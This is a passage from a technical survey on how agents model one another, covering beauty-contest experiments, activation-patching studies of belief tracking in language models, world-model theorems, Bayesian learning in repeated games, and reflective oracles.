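When p was below 1, nobody chose 0 in the first round. Almost half of the guesses were near the one-step or two-step number, with few in between, and at most 10% of players reasoned three or more steps. Stopping at two steps was also close to the best choice. With p = 1/2, a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been much further from the target than one who stopped at 12.5.

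Over the next three rounds the guesses fell quickly. With p = 1/2, more than half of the players ended up below 1. This fall does not by itself show that players reasoned more deeply, because when Nagel counted the steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. In the last round with p = 1/2, though, 44% of guesses were at three steps or more. The guesses also no longer clustered around the predicted numbers. Nagel proposes a simpler rule for these rounds, which involves no beliefs about other players' beliefs. A player compares the fraction of the previous average that he chose with the fraction that would have won, and moves towards the winning fraction. Among players who had not just won, 73% of changes went in this direction.

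Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated depth across many games with the model from which Hoang and Low took their mixture of lower levels. The share of players at step k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Here τ, the model's only adjustable number, is the average number of steps. Its median estimate over 24 sets of beauty-contest data was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 accounted for the results of nearly 100 games. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a general-purpose value, which puts about 22% of players at zero steps, 33% at one, 25% at two and 19% at three or more. With p = 2/3, a two-step player then believes that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33, so he expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. The model predicts an average guess between 33 and 34 for the whole population, a little below the 36.7 that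 Nagel observed.

Shallow reasoning can also produce behaviour that looks like equilibrium. In one game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market, and each wants to enter only if the number of entrants will not exceed a known demand. The number who enter is very close to the demand even on the first attempt, as equilibrium theory predicts, but Camerer and colleagues' model produces the same pattern with a similar value of τ. Play near an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that the players have worked out one another's strategies.

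### What a measured depth measures

These estimates all come from fitting models to people's choices, and more than one model can fit the same choices. Camerer and colleagues report that plain level-k reasoning fits their data about as well as the mixture model does, although the two models attribute quite different beliefs to the same person. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) tested four models of human play more strictly, using nine experimental datasets to measure how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. This guards against overfitting, but it still tests predictions of behaviour, not whether people hold the beliefs a model attributes to them.

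A player's measured depth also depends on the starting number. With p = 1/2, someone who guesses 25 has taken one step from 50 but two from 100, which is where a player would start if he were ruling out impossible averages. Nagel prefers 50 because starting from 100 can't explain the clusters observed with p = 4/3, where every step from 100 leads back to 100. That is a reasonable argument about the group, but it doesn't show how any one person arrived at 25.

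Critics of these estimates also object that depth may reflect a player's beliefs about the opponents more than the player's own limits. Someone who guesses 22 may be unable to reason past two steps, or may follow the whole argument and expect the others to stop at one. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, separate these explanations by comparing games with many players to games with two. With two players, 2/3 of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose, and a player who sees this doesn't need to predict the other's reasoning. If doubts about others were the whole explanation, everyone would choose 0 in the two-player game. The cognitive-hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts that about 78% will. According to Camerer and colleagues, people do choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model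 predicts. This suggests that players' own limits matter too. Camerer and colleagues also cite evidence that people with better working memory are modestly more likely to eliminate bad strategies step by step.

The failure in the two-player game also shows that a depth estimated from one game may not apply to another. An average of 1.5 steps usefully summarizes how groups of people play unfamiliar games, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a fixed capacity of the human mind.

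### Reading and altering a network's activations

No experimenter can copy an expectation from one player's brain into another's, but the equivalent is easy in an artificial neural network. The early work on how networks predict agents nevertheless judged them by their outputs alone. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced the machine theory of mind network, or ToMnet, which learns to predict agents from examples of their behaviour. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe and want.)

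Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, used ToMnet as a baseline in a grid game. Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, and neither knows the other's goal. An observer must infer Bob's goal, which requires working out what Bob thinks Alice is trying to do. ToMnet did poorly. Jha and colleagues' method, a fast approximation to an interactive POMDP, was about as accurate with six samples as checking all 90 combinations of goals. A network suggests goals for Alice, and the program checks each one against how an agent with that goal would plan. The network alone was right only about 17% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from the checking. The comparison is a little unfair to ToMnet, since Jha and colleagues also used explicit planning to generate the players' moves.

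Later studies examine the internal representations of language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, called activations, that it revises layer by layer. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a way of decoding activations with two copies of the same model. The first copy processes a dialogue. The experimenters insert its activations from one layer into the second copy, then ask the second copy what a speaker believes, wants or intends. A correct answer shows that the activations carried enough information to work out the speaker's state of mind. It does not show whether the first copy would have used that information, or how much of the inference the second copy made.

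In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) altered language models' activations to see whether their answers changed. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container, for example one with beer and the other with coffee, and then asked what one character believes a container holds. If the character could not have seen it being filled, the correct answer is "unknown". They tested three models from 2024, chiefly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model already answered correctly.

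Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. For example, the first story might mention beer and then coffee, with coffee as the correct answer, while the second mentions tea first, with tea as the correct answer. When they copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the drink by that layer. When they copied the activations at a layer between 34 and 52, the answer consistently became beer, which is wrong for both stories. They had predicted this. On their account, the activations at those layers hold a pointer to whichever drink comes first, which is beer in the first story.

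The pointer depends on marks that the model makes earlier. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and attaches the marks of the character and container to the drink that goes with them. It then uses the marks of the character and container in the question to find the right drink. Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. In other stories, a sentence states whether Bob can see what Carla is doing. The researchers copied this sentence's activations from a story in which he can see her into one in which he can't. When they did this between layers 10 and 23, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of her drink. Copying only this sentence's activations at later layers had no such effect, because by then the model had passed the information on to the question.

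This is good evidence that the models use an internal record of who knows what. The visibility experiment is the most convincing part because it changed what Bob knows without changing the drinks. The other results could reflect a general way of looking things up in a text, and Prakash and colleagues think that lookbacks play a basic part in reasoning about context. The stories are also very different from matching pennies, since no payoff depends on whether the model is right, the characters have no beliefs about each other's beliefs, and none of them is trying to predict the model.

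Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in BigToM, a separate set of stories, so it is probably not a quirk of their own wording. But they cite several studies in which language models failed theory-of-mind tasks, including Ullman's 2023 work on trivial changes to familiar stories. Their own stories specify that the containers are opaque, and a reader who missed that word could give the wrong answer. Since they examined only stories that the model got right, their experiments can't show which step fails when a rewording leads to a wrong answer.

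A model that tracks another agent's beliefs correctly may still not act on them. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which is accuracy in predicting another agent, from *functional* theory of mind, which is how little reward an agent loses by failing to adapt to the others. Suppose a player in matching pennies wins by matching an opponent who always plays tails. If the player predicts tails every round but keeps playing heads, it has perfect literal theory of mind and loses every round.

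### What competence guarantees

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that every capable agent needs a model of its environment, which experiments on particular networks cannot show. The proof assumes a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach s, then take a, then reach s′", or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

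An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. The agent's first action commits it either to the door opening at most k times in ten pushes or to it opening more than k times. With k = 6, "at most" succeeds 35% of the time, so a perfectly competent agent chooses "more than". With k = 7, "at most" succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent chooses that instead. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.7. Deeper goals allow more pushes and so a more precise estimate. If an agent is competent on goals up to depth 201, its choices reveal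 the probability to within about 0.065, even if it achieves only half the best possible success rate.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their first action, because they can be optimal without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A's best response in one round of matching pennies reveals little more, only whether he thinks heads is more or less likely than tails.

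The theorem concerns information that an outsider can recover from an agent's choices, so it is closest to decoding, as the term is used above, but with behaviour in place of activations. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. It still establishes more than a good fit, because the outsider recovers the true behaviour of the environment rather than just beliefs that would make the agent's choices look sensible.

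### An opponent in place of the environment

Whether the theorem extends to opponents depends on how far an opponent resembles a door. Suppose that B's next move depends only on the current state, with fixed probabilities. A can then treat her as part of the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(c | s) · T(s′ | s, a, c)

where the sum runs over B's possible actions c, and T gives the effect of both actions together. If all the assumptions hold, a competent A must encode the left-hand side. He need not encode B's strategy separately, because different strategies may produce the same total. *MetaMind* (2026), a proposal for world models in settings with several agents, notes the same ambiguity: one change in what an agent observes can have several explanations in terms of what the others did. When both pennies are visible and the state records them, the ambiguity disappears and A must encode B's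 probabilities. But these describe her behaviour and contain nothing about her beliefs, so they amount to a subintentional model.

Even simple opponents can violate the other assumptions. The method needs to return to the same situation many times, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who responds to a single defection by defecting forever makes mutual cooperation unreachable from then on. In matching pennies, the tally-keeper's total can grow without limit, so a state that includes it has infinitely many possible values, and no earlier total ever comes back.

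If B has a finite memory that can return to its earlier conditions, counting the memory as part of the state restores the fixed probabilities, but A can't see that memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such hidden states and to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Applying the extension to opponents has a drawback, because its goals refer to the true states. A would have to be competent at goals such as "bring B's memory into condition m, then into condition m′", which he might achieve without knowing it. Assuming he has that competence already assumes a good deal about his grasp of B's mind. Cifuentes observes that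 if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

The hardest case is an opponent who predicts A. The method compares A's choices under many goals and assumes that the environment is the same each time. If B can tell which goal A is pursuing, she may act differently for each, and there is no single set of probabilities to recover. A could add his own goal to the description of the state, but then every bet would concern a different environment. In the extreme case, B foresees every move of a deterministic A, so he never matches her penny. The best possible success rate is then zero, and every deterministic policy achieves it, including one that contains no information about B.

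## Whether two learners can each have the other as a hypothesis

A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent who adapts to him, as long as her strategy is among his hypotheses. This is harder to satisfy when she is a Bayesian player too, because her strategy is then a best response to her beliefs about him. His hypotheses have to include that best response, and hers have to include his best response to his beliefs about her. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who meet this condition end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Much of the later work is about whether players can meet it.

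### What counts as a grain of truth

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the condition for a class 𝒫 of strategies and a class of games. From player i's point of view, the game and the other players' strategies together form an environment. Let νᵢ be the true environment and ξᵢ the player's belief about it. The classes contain a grain of truth if, for every player i, every game in the class and every choice of strategies from 𝒫 by the others,

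νᵢ ≪ ξᵢ, and some best response to ξᵢ belongs to 𝒫.

The symbol ≪ stands for absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive true probability also has positive probability under the player's belief. This includes events that concern the whole infinite game, such as "B plays tails only finitely often". The strong form of the condition also requires ξᵢ to be a weighted average of hypotheses that includes the true environment with some weight w > 0. The true probability of any event is then at most 1/w times the probability the player assigns to it.

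The weak form, absolute continuity, is slightly more permissive. Suppose B plays tails in round t with probability 1/2ᵗ, while A is certain that the probability is 1/4ᵗ. B will almost surely play tails only finitely often, and A gives every such sequence positive probability, so absolute continuity holds. But A underestimates the probability of an opening run of tails by a factor that grows without limit as the run gets longer, so A's belief cannot contain B's strategy at any fixed positive weight.

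A player can also learn without either form. For example, A might believe that B tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the true chance of heads is 60%, A's forecasts will approach 60%. But A gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 60%, so absolute continuity fails.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which all players see one another's moves, know their own payoffs and discount the future. Let μ be the true probability distribution over infinite courses of play, and μᵢ the distribution that player i expects. If every player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs, and μ ≪ μᵢ for every i, then

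for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time t_ε after which play is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium,

meaning a set of strategies from which no player could gain more than ε by switching. Absolute continuity makes the players' forecasts converge to the truth, and players who respond optimally to correct forecasts are nearly in equilibrium. They may still be wrong about what an opponent would do in situations that never come up. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by rewriting the strategies in those situations to match the players' beliefs, which leaves the course of play almost unchanged. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

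### Cooperate until time t

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let g_t be the grim trigger strategy that cooperates for t rounds, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. The class contains g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, together with g_∞, which never defects first.

This class contains a best response to any prior A has over it. Once either player has defected, every B in the class defects forever, so A should too. Before that, A only has to decide when to defect if B has not. He chooses some number t, possibly infinite, and following that plan is the same as playing g_t.

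This example uses the payoffs from the earlier table, with each round counting 90% as much as the one before. Both players have cooperated for nine rounds, and A thinks B is equally likely to be g_∞ or g₁₀. If A defects in round 10, he gets 5 and then 1 per round, for a discounted total of 14. If he cooperates until B defects, he gets 30 against g_∞ and 11.1 against g₁₀, or 20.55 on average, so he plays g_∞. If he had given g_∞ a probability below about 15%, he would have defected in round 10, just before he expected B to, which means playing g₉. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that two such players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, defect forever.

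The example depends on no strategy in the class being forgiving. According to Leike and colleagues, it fails as soon as the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If tit-for-tat replaces g_∞ in A's beliefs, the best average that any strategy in the enlarged class can get is still 20.55. But A could defect once in round 10, cooperate in rounds 11 and 12, and go on cooperating only if B cooperates in round 12. He would get 29.3 instead of 30 against tit-for-tat, and 12.3 instead of 11.1 against g₁₀, which raises the average to 20.8. No grim trigger ever returns to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first, so A's best response is now outside the class. B would then have to consider opponents who defect once and return to cooperation, and her best response to them might be yet another new strategy.

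### Evil twins

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives an example in matching pennies where the players go wrong almost at once. Each gives positive probability to only three strategies for the other: tossing a fair coin every round, always playing heads, and always playing tails. If B's first move is heads, A can rule out "always tails", so A, who wins by matching, plays heads from then on. By the same reasoning, B plays the opposite of A's first move from then on. If either player sees the other break the pattern, only the fair coin is left, so every move looks equally good and that player has no reason to change.

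Suppose both open with heads. From round 2 onwards, A plays heads, B plays tails, and A loses every round, certain that B is tossing a coin. If they had opened with different moves, B would have lost these rounds instead. Neither player had considered that the other might react to anything.

Longer lists of hypotheses do not cure this. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves it for two-player repeated games with discounting in which each player sees the other's moves. Take a set of strategies for each player, and think of it as what the opponent considers possible. In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy these three premises together:

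- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, each one's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player's set contains a strategy that is within ε of optimal, given that player's beliefs, at every point the player thinks the game might reach.
- Diversity: for every randomising strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability. And for every deterministic strategy in one player's set and every way of relabelling its moves, the other player's set contains a strategy that makes the relabelled moves in almost every round.

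The proof is short for matching pennies. Let s be any deterministic strategy in A's set. By diversity, B's set contains a strategy that plays the opposite of s in almost every round, which Nachbar calls an evil twin of s. If A plays s against its evil twin, he loses almost every round, and by learnability he comes to expect this. But he could break even by tossing a coin, so s was not optimal. Randomising strategies in A's set are not optimal either. If one were close to optimal, a deterministic strategy built from its more probable moves would be too, and A's set contains such a strategy. So nothing in A's set is optimal, and consistency fails.

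An evil twin need not be intended to harm anyone. For example, in a game where both players win by choosing different sides, the evil twin of s is s itself.

If the players are impatient enough, the theorem covers every game in which neither has a weakly dominant move, meaning one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It covers players of any patience when the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed move is below the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to. In matching pennies these payoffs are −1 and 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant and both payoffs are 1, so the theorem does not apply, and the grim triggers can succeed.

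In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) describes a predicament in which each player chooses a strategy that his opponent was certain he would not play.

Nachbar argues that a sensible player's hypotheses should include the evil twin because a few extra lines of code turn a program for s into a program for its relabelled version. A player who could learn to predict the first but never the second would keep making wrong forecasts without noticing a very simple pattern. He concedes that this standard of caution is based only on the complexity of strategies, not payoffs, and that a better theory of prudent belief might not meet it. In matching pennies, at least, the diversity premise is hard to reject, because a capable B is trying to play the opposite of A's strategy.

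### Payoffs drawn at random

Foster and Young reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their players do not know one another's exact payoffs, because each payoff includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Given their forecasts, the players maximise expected payoff exactly. Foster and Young show that in some very simple games, these players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

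Wyeth and colleagues outline the argument for matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If A happens to draw a payoff of 1.01 instead of 1 for matching on heads, then in a single round he is indifferent only if he thinks B will play heads with probability exactly 200/401. Provided A's beliefs do not depend on the payoff he drew, the chance that they match the required probability exactly is zero. The same is true of B, so neither randomises. Two players who make definite moves in matching pennies cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions.

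### Giving something up

Foster and Young's argument does not apply to a player who tolerates small losses. When B tosses a fair coin, A loses only 0.0025 points a round by tossing one too, so he can do it if he ignores differences of that size. Tolerating small losses does not avoid Nachbar's theorem, because its consistency premise already requires only nearly optimal strategies.

Players can instead stop being Bayesian. Nachbar mentions a later model by Foster and Young in which players sometimes discard their beliefs and form new ones, which Bayes' rule does not permit. He also notes that his theorem has no implications for learners whose forecasts are partly random. The drawback is that such a player's behaviour may not be optimal under any prior, and optimality was the original reason for being Bayesian.

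Fictitious play uses Bayes' rule but gives up consistency. Each player in effect assumes that the opponent tosses the same biased coin every round, and updates beliefs about the bias. Both players violate this assumption because they respond to what they have seen, and Nachbar compares each to someone who is certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent. Their forecasts still converge in matching pennies, but Shapley showed that in games with more than two moves they may never converge, and play then cycles.

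The remaining option is to restrict the class of strategies. If A and B are each certain that the other tosses a fair coin, both can toss one, and their beliefs are learnable and consistent. But they are then in equilibrium before the first round, and this equilibrium is fragile, because if A gives any weight to "always heads" and the rest to the coin, playing heads becomes strictly better for A than tossing.

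Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) weakens the learnability requirement instead, so that players must be able to learn optimal play but not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with optimising in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This makes sense for coordination games, where no player has a reason to be an evil twin. Wyeth and colleagues' solution, which uses reflective oracles, keeps the relabelled strategies but drops the requirement that every randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart.

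### Two copies of AIXI

Letting the class contain every strategy and putting a prior over it does not help, because the diagonal argument also works against probabilistic forecasts. An opponent who always makes the move with the lower forecast probability keeps the forecast off by at least one half in every round.

There are only countably many computable strategies, so a prior can give weight to them all, but Nachbar shows that no program can compute such a prior. If a player's beliefs are computable, a program can find a nearly optimal response to them, but the beliefs must leave out some computable opponents. A player whose beliefs include every computable opponent has no computable best response.

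AIXI's hypotheses include every program, but no program can compute AIXI's own moves, so AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. Suppose AIXI plays matching pennies against B, knows the rules, is uncertain only about B's strategy, and breaks ties in a fixed way. If a program could compute AIXI's moves, B could be a program that runs it and plays the opposite. This B would be among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI would learn to predict B's moves. Yet AIXI would still lose every round, when it could break even by tossing a coin. An optimal strategy would not do this, so no program can compute AIXI's moves.

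AIXI's hypotheses also include strategies whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, but AIXI itself is still not among them. Each of its possible moves has probability 0 or 1, so if a program could approximate these probabilities from below, it could identify AIXI's move by waiting for one approximation to rise above zero. AIXI's moves would then be computable, which they are not. So when two copies of AIXI play each other, neither has the other as a hypothesis.

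If AIXI has to learn the rules as well, the proof takes more work, because AIXI might attribute its losses to a world in which every move loses. More generally, Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Nachbar credits the statistician Dawid with a similar point, made in 1985, that a cautious Bayesian's forecasting rule is more complicated than any process the Bayesian thinks possible.

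### Ten bits

A Bayesian keeps one guarantee against any opponent at all. Score a forecaster by charging log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A fair-coin forecast costs one bit per round, and a certain and correct forecast costs nothing. Let ξ be a Bayesian mixture that gives weight w to some hypothesis h. The probability ξ(x) of any sequence of moves x is an average that includes h(x) with weight w, so ξ(x) ≥ w · h(x). Taking logarithms gives

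log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/h(x)) + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the game lasts. If h has prior weight w = 1/1024, the excess is at most ten bits.

This is compatible with doing very badly, as in the earlier example where A is sure that B is tossing a coin while she plays tails every round. If his prior gave the coin one half and each of the constant strategies a quarter, then after n rounds, for any n ≥ 2, he has lost n + 1 bits, only one more than the coin hypothesis. But he forecasts tails at 50% each round and it comes up every time, so his forecasts are badly calibrated and never improve. He also loses a point per round to an opponent he could beat by playing tails.

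The bound is only as useful as the best hypothesis it covers. Suppose A had also given a weight of 1/1024 to "heads once, then tails forever". By round 3, his only remaining hypotheses are this one and that B is tossing a coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin, so even this small weight makes him play tails, and he wins. B, who had expected heads, now concludes that A is tossing a coin, sees no reason to change, and loses every round from then on.

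Even a grain of truth does not ensure that a player acts well. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose A is 95% sure that B is playing g₁₀ and gives tit-for-tat the other 5%, and B is in fact playing tit-for-tat. A defects in round 10. B defects in reply, as g₁₀ would have, so A learns nothing about which strategy B is playing. A could cooperate again to see whether B does the same, but with tit-for-tat at only 5%, he expects to lose more than he gains by trying. Both players therefore defect forever, and A gets 1 per round when he could have had 3, even though his forecasts are right every time.

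Leike and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem for agents that do not know the game they are playing. If such an agent believes that an action could do permanent damage, it may never try the action and so never learn that it was wrong. They use Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A would then eventually draw tit-for-tat, cooperate, and find out that B forgives, but he would be making a bad bet by his own beliefs each time he did so.

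## Reflective oracles and consistent mutual prediction

Two copies of AIXI cannot include each other among their hypotheses, because each is more powerful than anything it considers possible. To predict each other, agents need answers to questions about machines as powerful as themselves. Neither ordinary computation nor the usual kind of oracle provides these answers.

### Machines that predict only weaker machines

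Suppose A and B are programs playing matching pennies. If each runs the other's code to see which side it will pick, the simulations nest forever and neither picks a side. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who pointed out that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but cannot predict them perfectly while taking part in the game.

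A halting oracle correctly answers, for any ordinary program, whether it will ever stop. With one, A can beat any ordinary program. He asks the oracle whether B's program stops and, if it does, runs it to see her move. But if B has a halting oracle too, her program is no longer ordinary, and A's oracle does not apply to it.

No oracle that always gives a definite answer can correctly predict every program that consults it. Someone could write a program that queries the oracle about the program's own output, 0 or 1, and then outputs the other value. A stronger oracle can answer questions about programs that use the first oracle, but not about programs that use the stronger one, and the same limit applies at every level of the hierarchy. Two players with oracles at the same level therefore have the same problem predicting each other as two players without oracles.

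### Definite answers, except on the borderline

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid the hierarchy by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Their programs can toss coins and can consult an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult O as well. The oracle is *reflective* if, for every p and every M that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1:

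- when M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes with certainty;
- when M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers no with certainty;
- when the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The probability that M outputs 1 depends on how O answers M's queries, so all of O's answers must be consistent with one another. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) specifies that each call uses fresh randomness, so a program that makes the same borderline query twice may get two different answers.

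With such an oracle, one program can work out another's probabilities without running it. It queries the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the probability down to a range of 1/1,024. Neither program simulates the other, so there is no loop. If the probability is exactly ½, repeated queries about ½ may return both yes and no, which would prove that it is ½. But the oracle may also give the same answer every time, so a program can't rely on this test.

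The definition is slightly longer for programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, it must also answer between those values as if M output 1 with some fixed probability q, which in effect divides the missing 20% between the two outputs. The oracle can assign missing probability this way for every program that never stops, so its answers need not show which programs those are. Leike and colleagues prove that no program for deciding halting works with every reflective oracle.

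### A program that does the opposite

Let L be a program that queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. L then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. (A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the oracle returns yes with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If x is less than ½, L outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle must say yes with certainty. That makes x equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If x is greater than ½, L outputs 1 with probability less than ½, so the oracle must say no with certainty. That makes x equal to 0, which is also a contradiction. If x is exactly ½, L outputs 1 with probability ½, the borderline case in which the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to L's question with probability ½.

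The oracle's odds of saying yes depend on the question. If L asks about 0.7 instead of ½, the diagonal argument still rules out any definite answer, and the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 0.7, so the oracle must say yes 30% of the time.

### Matching pennies without a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two moves, 1 and 0. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(1) and u(0) be what the moves earn. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

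(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

averaged over whatever the other players do. This exceeds ½ exactly when move 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and plays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. That is a best response, and when the moves are equally good, either answer will do. The agent never runs E. It makes a single call to the oracle and stops, so other programs can safely run the agent.

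In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let move 1 be heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that A and B play heads. A's expected payoff is b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so A's E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. B's expected payoff is 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so B's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. A is in effect asking whether B is more likely than not to play heads, and B whether A is more likely than not to play tails.

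If b were greater than ½, A would certainly play heads, so B would certainly play tails and b would be 0. If b were less than ½, A would certainly play tails, so B would certainly play heads and b would be 1. So b must be ½. If a were anything but ½, b would be 0 or 1, so a must also be ½.

This is the Nash equilibrium, although neither agent chooses to randomize. Each follows the oracle's randomized answer to a borderline question, and no other probabilities would be consistent.

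The result extends to any one-round game with finitely many players and moves. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. They see this as a foundation for game theory that doesn't treat players as special, because A's model of the world is a single program that includes B in the same way it includes a rock or a cloud.

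The agent still treats its own move as separate from the rest of the world, which it holds fixed while comparing its options. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability c, defecting yields 1 + c more than cooperating, in the units of the earlier table. The agent therefore defects even against an exact copy of itself.

### Why such an oracle exists

The program L illustrates why a reflective oracle exists. If the oracle says yes with probability x, L's resulting behavior determines what that probability should have been. The correct probability is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above it. When x is exactly ½, any probability from 0 to 1 is correct, so a graph of the correct probability against x has a vertical line at ½ joining the two levels. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there, and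 this happens on the vertical line at ½. Without random answers, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would drop from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

The full proof does the same for all programs and queries at once. A guess consists of two infinite lists, one with the probability of a yes for each query and the other with each program's probability of outputting 1. A correction step then revises both lists. For each query, it compares the program's listed probability with p to get the correct probability of a yes. It also recalculates each program's probability from the program's next step. If that step is a coin toss, the new probability is the average of the program's probabilities after heads and after tails. If it is a call to the oracle, the new probability is the average of those after a yes and after a no, weighted by the listed probability of a yes. Where the rules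 leave a value open, every allowed value counts as a possible correction.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some guess is among its own corrections, and such a guess is a reflective oracle. The theorem requires that the possible corrections of any guess form a nonempty closed set that contains every point between any two of its members. It also requires that small changes in the guess never make the corrections jump, as they would if the vertical line were missing.

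Fallenstein and colleagues also use Nash equilibrium to prove that a reflective oracle exists for any finite set of queries that lead only to one another, provided there is a limit on how often each program consults the oracle. They treat each query as a player who earns p for answering no and the probability that M outputs 1 for answering yes. Extra players copy these answers in case a program asks the same question more than once. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives the probabilities with which a reflective oracle answers each query. Reflective oracles can be used to find Nash equilibria, and this proof shows that finding equilibria is also a way to construct the oracle for such sets.

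### From one round to learning

In a one-round game, each agent's model of the world already includes the other's program. Leike and colleagues then studied agents that know neither the game nor their opponents. These agents' hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a given reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never stop, and the oracle fills in the probability they leave unassigned. A Bayesian agent gives each program some weight and acts on the weighted average.

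For this agent to be among its own hypotheses, a program with the oracle must be able to make both its forecasts and its choices. The oracle makes the forecasting possible. Choosing is harder because, when two moves have exactly equal values, a program can estimate both to any precision without ever establishing that they are equal. So the agent asks the oracle which move is better, as in matching pennies, and the oracle answers randomly if they are tied. A deterministic optimal strategy always exists, but typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

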